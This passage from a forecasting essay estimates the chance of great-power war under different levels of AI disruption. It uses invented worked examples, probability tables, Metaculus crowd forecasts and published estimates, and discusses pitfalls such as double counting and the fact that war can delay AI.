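The incident channel might not have helped with the Chinese ship either. American officials didn't know there had been an AI incident until they examined the report, and by then they no longer needed to warn anyone. An ordinary military hotline would have been more useful, if Washington had been willing to discuss its intelligence and Beijing had answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The new channel is more promising for accidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers during a test, because a quick admission could keep the other government from treating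 the break-in as a deliberate attack.

### Which way the forecast should move

The table shows how each item should change a forecast made without it.

| Item | War over AI supremacy | Any great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| American lead of several months | Up, if leaders come to see AI as decisive | Up slightly, for the same reason |
| American talk of winning the race | Up slightly | Little change |
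| China's emphasis on wide use of AI | Down | Down slightly |
| Stokes's report and the reactions | Up very slightly | Little change |
| Iran's attacks on data centres | Little change | Little change |
| The Chinese ship | No change | Up slightly |
| The dialogue and incident channel | Down very slightly | Down slightly |

These changes apply in full to Clare's base rate but only in part to recent crowd forecasts, which probably already reflect much of the same news.

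Forecasters should give China's emphasis on wide use of AI more weight than the speeches and reports, because it is the best available evidence of what the trailing state believes. They should reverse that adjustment if China moves large sums from AI Plus into a single secretive project, or if its leaders begin to warn publicly that they would not tolerate an American superintelligence.

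## A worked forecast, level by level

The forecast below applies the rule of total probability to the chance of any great-power war from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031. All of its inputs are invented. The evidence from 2026 bears on different parts of the forecast, since a longer American lead, a change of mind in Beijing and a sudden advance in AI would each alter the chance of war in a different way. The forecast keeps these parts separate so that readers can replace any number they disagree with and recalculate the result.

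### Three levels of disruption

Each level needs signs that an outsider could check.

| Sign by the end of 2031 | Modest | Large | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | American and Chinese growth stay within 2 percentage points of their 2026 rates | At least one is 2–8 points higher | At least one is more than 8 points higher |
| Military effect | The newest AI seldom decides a fight between forces of equal size | The newest AI usually decides it | A force with the newest AI usually beats one several times its size |
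| Speed | Research that once took ten years takes more than five | It takes one to five years | It takes less than a year |

If the signs indicate different levels, the median applies, so every future belongs to exactly one level. For example, a world with extreme speed, a large military effect and modest growth is at the large level. The levels still describe how far AI would get if no great-power war interrupted it.

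Now take two forecasters, Anna and Ben, who agree about war but not about AI.

| Level | Chance of war at this level | Anna's chance of the level | Ben's chance of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 3% | 50% | 35% |
| Large | 5% | 35% | 25% |
| Extreme | 12% | 15% | 40% |
| **Total chance of war** | | **about 5%** | **about 7%** |

Anna's total is 0.5 × 3% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.15 × 12% = 5.05%, and Ben's is 7.1%. The extreme level accounts for about a third of Anna's risk and two thirds of Ben's. Anna and Ben already agree on every conditional forecast, so only evidence about AI, not arguments about deterrence or Chinese intentions, would bring their totals closer.

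A third forecaster, Maria, shares Anna's view of AI but gives war a 26% chance at the extreme level. Her total is about 7%, the same as Ben's. If all three moved ten percentage points of probability from "modest" to "extreme", Anna's and Ben's totals would each rise by 0.9 points and Maria's by 2.3. Two people with the same overall forecast can therefore revise it by very different amounts in response to the same news about AI.

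Clare's method, which ignores AI, gives about 4.5% for a five-year period, so these totals are at least realistic in size, though that doesn't support the individual rows. For the chances of each level, Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the AI experts in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. With exactly even odds, Anna's 15% would follow from a 30% chance that AI outperforms people at most tasks early enough, and Ben's 40% from an 80% chance.

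### Adding what leaders believe

The 12% at the extreme level is itself an average. Suppose there is a 30% chance that leaders foresee extreme AI while an attack could still stop it. If they do, the chance of war is 30%. If they don't, it is 4%, from accidents and older quarrels. The figure for the extreme level is then

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 4% = 11.8%.

The next table changes only the chance that leaders foresee extreme AI in time.

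| Chance that leaders foresee it | War at the extreme level | Anna's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 11.8% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 60% | 19.6% | 6.2% | 10.1% |

Anna and Ben disagree sharply about AI, but their forecasts of war are nearly the same if leaders are unlikely to see extreme AI coming. If the chance that leaders see it coming is 60%, the forecasts differ by four percentage points. So how much a forecast of AI should change a forecast of war depends partly on how likely leaders are to see extreme AI coming.

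False alarms should be estimated the same way. If, at the modest level, there is a 5% chance that leaders will wrongly expect decisive AI, and a 20% chance of war if they do, false alarms account for one of the three percentage points in that row.

### Adding the lead and the nuclear deterrent

The 30% chance of war when leaders foresee extreme AI is an average too. The chance varies with how long the lead is and whether the threatened state still trusts its nuclear deterrent. In the table, a "short" lead is no longer than the delay an attack would cause. Each cell gives its share of the cases in which leaders foresee extreme AI, then the chance of war in that cell.

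| | Deterrent looks secure | Deterrent looks doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| **Short lead** | 50% of cases, 26% chance of war | 10% of cases, 60% chance of war |
| **Long lead** | 25% of cases, 8% chance of war | 15% of cases, 60% chance of war |

The average is 13% + 6% + 2% + 9% = 30%. If the deterrent were certain to look secure, with the same mix of leads as in that column, the average would fall to 20% and the extreme-level figure to about 9%. If it were certain to look doubtful, the two figures would rise to 60% and about 21%.

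The lead matters much less in this example. The extreme-level figure would be about 12% if the lead were certain to be short and 11% if it were certain to be long. A long lead makes an attack less useful, but it also makes a state more likely to doubt its deterrent, and here the two effects almost cancel. A forecaster who adjusted for the lead and the deterrent separately would miss this.

Metaculus has crowd forecasts relevant to both inputs. In October 2025, 34 forecasters on *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) put the chance at 30%, close to the table's 25%. The same page showed an 8% chance of a third world war on the same timescale. Even if every such war happened in a world where deterrence no longer held, the chance of one in those worlds would be only 8/30, or 27%. The table's 60% entries look high by comparison, although many great-power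 wars would fall short of a world war. Replacing both 60% entries with 27% would lower the extreme-level figure from about 12% to about 9%.

Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) is the question closest to the lead. A singleton is a world with a single decision-maker at the top. The forecast was 50%, but the 54 forecasters disagreed widely, with a range of 17% to 74%. The question is also an imperfect measure of the lead, because a world government created by treaty would also be a singleton.

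### Published forecasts of war given AI

No published forecast appears to give separate chances of great-power war for different levels of AI disruption, though two come fairly close.

The more explicit one is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and multiply the chances of ten necessary steps to get a probability of 0.4% by 2043. One step is that no war derails progress. Assuming the world is on course for transformative AGI, they put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%. A reader who thinks 0.4% is far too low can still use the 40%, because that estimate is conditional on AI progressing well.

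They started from other people's forecasts, which they read as implying a 36–71% chance that China attacks Taiwan and a 20–45% chance of a global war. They leaned towards lower figures, 30% and 10%, because their own lifetimes had been fairly peaceful. Then they raised their estimates because AI would give states more reason to fight and might upset the balance of power. They ask the reader to imagine being Russia's leader when the United States invents AGI, with Russia's exports, armed forces and standing at risk of collapse.

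Before any adjustment for AI, the chance of a global war, an attack on Taiwan, or both would be 30% if every global war also involved an attack on Taiwan, and 40% if the two never overlapped. AI therefore adds between zero and ten percentage points, which is less than their description of the adjustment as substantial suggests.

A 40% chance spread evenly over 19 years is about 13% per five years, close to the 12% in the worked forecast. But the two figures cover different events, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States stayed out would count as a severe war but not as a great-power war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that they are not experts in war and call the 40% a subjective judgement.

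The other forecast is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* It stood at 10%, with a range of 3% to 20%, when 37 people had answered. In Metaculus' slightly earlier figures, the mean was 13.5% and the median 10%, so a few forecasters were much more worried than the rest. By November 2025 it had fallen to 8%, with 60 forecasters, according to the page of another question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*

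These questions belong to a series of 33 called *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which assumes that AGI does not cause human extinction. The forum post that announced it, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, advises readers to trust the crowd on short-term geopolitics but to examine forecasters' reasoning before relying on some of their long-term predictions. That advice seems right here, since 60 people are a small crowd and nobody has experience forecasting the years after AGI.

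The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) asks Metaculus' professional forecasters how likely various confidence-building measures are to succeed, focusing particularly on AI in nuclear command systems. Their answers could inform an estimate of the chance that a crisis ends peacefully, but they are not a forecast of war.

### How to elicit and score a conditional forecast

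*Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains Metaculus's format for questions of this kind. A forecaster chooses a "parent" question, such as whether Microsoft's search engine Bing will reach a 5% market share, and a "child", such as whether the value of Google's parent company will fall below $1 trillion. Users then forecast the child twice, once for each answer to the parent. The crowd put the chance of Google's parent company falling below $1 trillion at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. One pair suggested at the launch was whether the United States would go to war with China by 2035 if China's GDP overtook America's by 2030. That pair concerns war after a shift in power, though not a shift caused by AI.

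Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that happens. If Anna entered 12% for war given extreme AI and 4% otherwise, then by her own estimate there would be an 85% chance that Metaculus never scored the 12%. Even if extreme AI arrived, five peaceful years would hardly show whether 12% or 4% was the better forecast, because peace would be likely either way. Scores become informative only over many pairs, such as those in Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran until the end of 2024. Metaculus has since added child questions with numerical answers, so forecasters could predict how many people a war would kill as well as whether it would happen.

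The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on an earlier step, finding the parent questions that matter most. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions, then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how each answer would change their forecast of extinction.

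They ranked the questions by **value of information**, meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Anna's numbers show why. Learning whether AI will be extreme would move her forecast of war from 5% to either 12% or about 4%, an average change of about 2 percentage points. A sign that would move it to 30%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, would change it by only 0.5 points on average. (This is a simplified version of the measure.)

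McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. The most informative question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response to them, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with about 0.3% for the best popular question.

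The sample was small, and the superforecasters spent at most a minute on each question. Most participants were either worried experts or sceptical superforecasters, so it is hard to tell whether skill or prior opinion explains their differences. And nobody can yet check whether they will change their minds as they predicted. Still, the result is a reason not to build a forecast of war from whichever AI questions happen to be popular.

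Experts may also be reluctant to supply the numbers. The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* notes that it is hard to get almost anyone to state beliefs as probabilities. It says emerging technologies are harder to predict than elections or economic indicators, because experts disagree about the mechanisms as well as the odds. For AI and war, it may be easier to get an expert to estimate one cell of a table, such as the chance of war if leaders are convinced and the deterrent looks secure, than the overall chance of war.

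### Four errors

A forecaster who combines several sources can easily **count the same risk twice**. A crowd forecast such as Metaculus's already accounts for AI, so it should be used as the total. Suppose Anna entered a crowd forecast of 5% as the chance of war under modest AI and raised the other rows in proportion, to about 8% and 20%. Her total would rise to 8.4%, although she had learned nothing new.

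Double counting can also happen within a row. If the 3% at the modest level already includes two percentage points for a war over Taiwan, and extreme AI would raise that risk to five points, the forecaster should add only the three-point increase. Kempkey and colleagues warn that forecasters may count the same risk more than once when separate paths to war share a driver, such as the spread of AI capabilities. They add that paths can also reinforce each other, and that treating them separately then makes the total too low.

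Comparing annual with cumulative risk can make AI look far more or far less dangerous than the forecaster intended. The historical rate of 2% a year looks tiny next to 12%, but it adds up to 9.6% over five years. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasts gave an 8% chance of a third world war by five years after AGI and a 22% chance of one before 2050. The first risk looks smaller, but it is about 1.7% a year if only the five years after AGI count, compared with 1.0% for the second. Taken literally, the first question's title also covers a world war before AGI. If AGI were four years away, the window would be nine years long and the annual risk about 0.9%, slightly lower than in the general forecast.

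Turning annual risks into cumulative ones also magnifies small mistakes. In three yearly polls that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite, about 8% of international relations experts expected a conflict over Taiwan within a year. An annual probability of 8% would compound to 71% over 15 years. But the share of experts who expect a conflict is not the probability of one, and the risk may change from year to year.

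An average can also hide when the risk is highest. If extreme AI arrives at the end of 2029 and the risk of war is 1% a year until then, a total risk of 12% by the end of 2031 implies almost 5% a year in 2030 and 2031.

It is a mistake to read the chance of war given AI as the chance of war caused by AI. Some of the wars counted in the 12% would have happened anyway. Even the gap between 12% and 3% need not be due to AI, because something else could make both AI progress and war more likely. Suppose a hostile rivalry and a calm one are equally likely. In the hostile one, governments spend heavily on AI, so extreme AI has a 25% chance, and war has a 9% chance whether or not extreme AI arrives. In the calm one, those chances are 5% and 1%. AI has no effect on war in this example, yet the chance of war is 7.7% in worlds with extreme AI and 4.5% in the rest, because most worlds with extreme AI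 are hostile ones.

This matters to a government that hopes to prevent war by slowing AI, because in that example slowing AI would not make war less likely. It doesn't matter to a forecaster who only wants to predict war, since extreme AI is still a sign of danger. Neither forecasting method establishes whether the link is causal. Metaculus accepts pairs in which one factor drives both events, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal.

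**War can delay AI**, and ignoring this distorts any comparison based on how far AI actually got. The main example is a war over Taiwan. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023, Taiwan made all of the most advanced AI chips. They list many ways an invasion could stop the supply. Taiwanese or American forces might sabotage the factories, skilled staff might refuse to work, or imports of neon gas and spare parts might stop. Moving production elsewhere would take years. Even without an invasion, the threat of war could slow AI by making investors reluctant to build in Taiwan.

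Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI would become extreme by 2031 without interruption, and an 8% chance of a US–China war over Taiwan early in the period, regardless of how AI develops. If that war always delays extreme AI beyond 2031, it occurs in 11% of the worlds without extreme AI by 2031 and in none of the worlds with it. A forecaster who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that extreme AI prevents war.

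Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own estimates show how large the distortion can be. They think a severe war would have a 75% chance of pushing transformative AGI past 2042. In worlds on course for AGI, that leaves a 30% chance of a war that delays it, a 10% chance of a war that doesn't, and a 60% chance of no such war. The chance of war is 40% if the condition is being on course for AGI, but only 10/70, or 14%, if the condition is that war has not kept AGI from arriving on time. (With a deadline of 2100, they put the chance that war derails AGI at only 10%, since there would be time to recover.)

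Metaculus' question about the years after AGI has the same problem. If a preventive war stopped AGI, there would be no "five years after AGI" in which to count it, so the question leaves out some of the wars that RAND and *The Manhattan Trap* are most concerned with.

A war over Taiwan could affect who leads in AI as well as how fast it progresses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. The war would probably slow progress by reducing the supply of chips, but it might also bring huge military spending on research. Traders in a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance that this spending would outweigh the loss of chips at only 18%. That is weak evidence, but it agrees with the more detailed argument about factories.

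### What should move each number

Each observation below should change a particular input rather than the total directly.

| Input | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extreme AI | Growth jumps in a leading economy, or new weapons go from design to mass use in months | Models keep improving but growth and research output barely change |
| Chance that leaders foresee it in time | A government takes over a leading AI company, or a head of state names a rival's AI in a threat | Governments keep selling advanced chips to rivals |
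| Chance of war if they do | A state answers sabotage of a data centre with force | States settle such an incident quietly, or agree to inspections |
| Chance that the lead is short | The gap narrows, or an attack proves hard to recover from | The gap widens, or engineers quickly repair sabotaged projects |
| Chance that the deterrent looks doubtful | A navy tracks a rival's missile submarines for weeks | Decoys and hidden launchers keep defeating the best sensors |
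| Chance of war if leaders foresee nothing | Armed encounters near Taiwan become more frequent, or more false AI reports reach commanders | Military hotlines work in a crisis, and officers check AI reports more carefully |

In November 2025, will_aldred's page showed a 20% chance that the American government would take control of an AI company or project before 2029. Suppose that, at the extreme level, the chance of a takeover is 45% if leaders foresee what is coming and 9% if they don't. With a 30% chance that leaders foresee it, the overall chance of a takeover is also about 20%. A takeover would then raise the chance that leaders foresee extreme AI from 30% to 68%, and the chance of war at that level from about 12% to 22%. Anna's total forecast would rise from 5% to 6.5%, and Ben's from 7% to 11%.

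Those figures hold only if the takeover does not change anyone's view of AI itself. If Anna took it as a sign that officials had seen evidence of an intelligence explosion, she should also raise her 15% chance of extreme AI. If she raised it to 25% and took the ten points from the modest level, her total would be about 8.4%.
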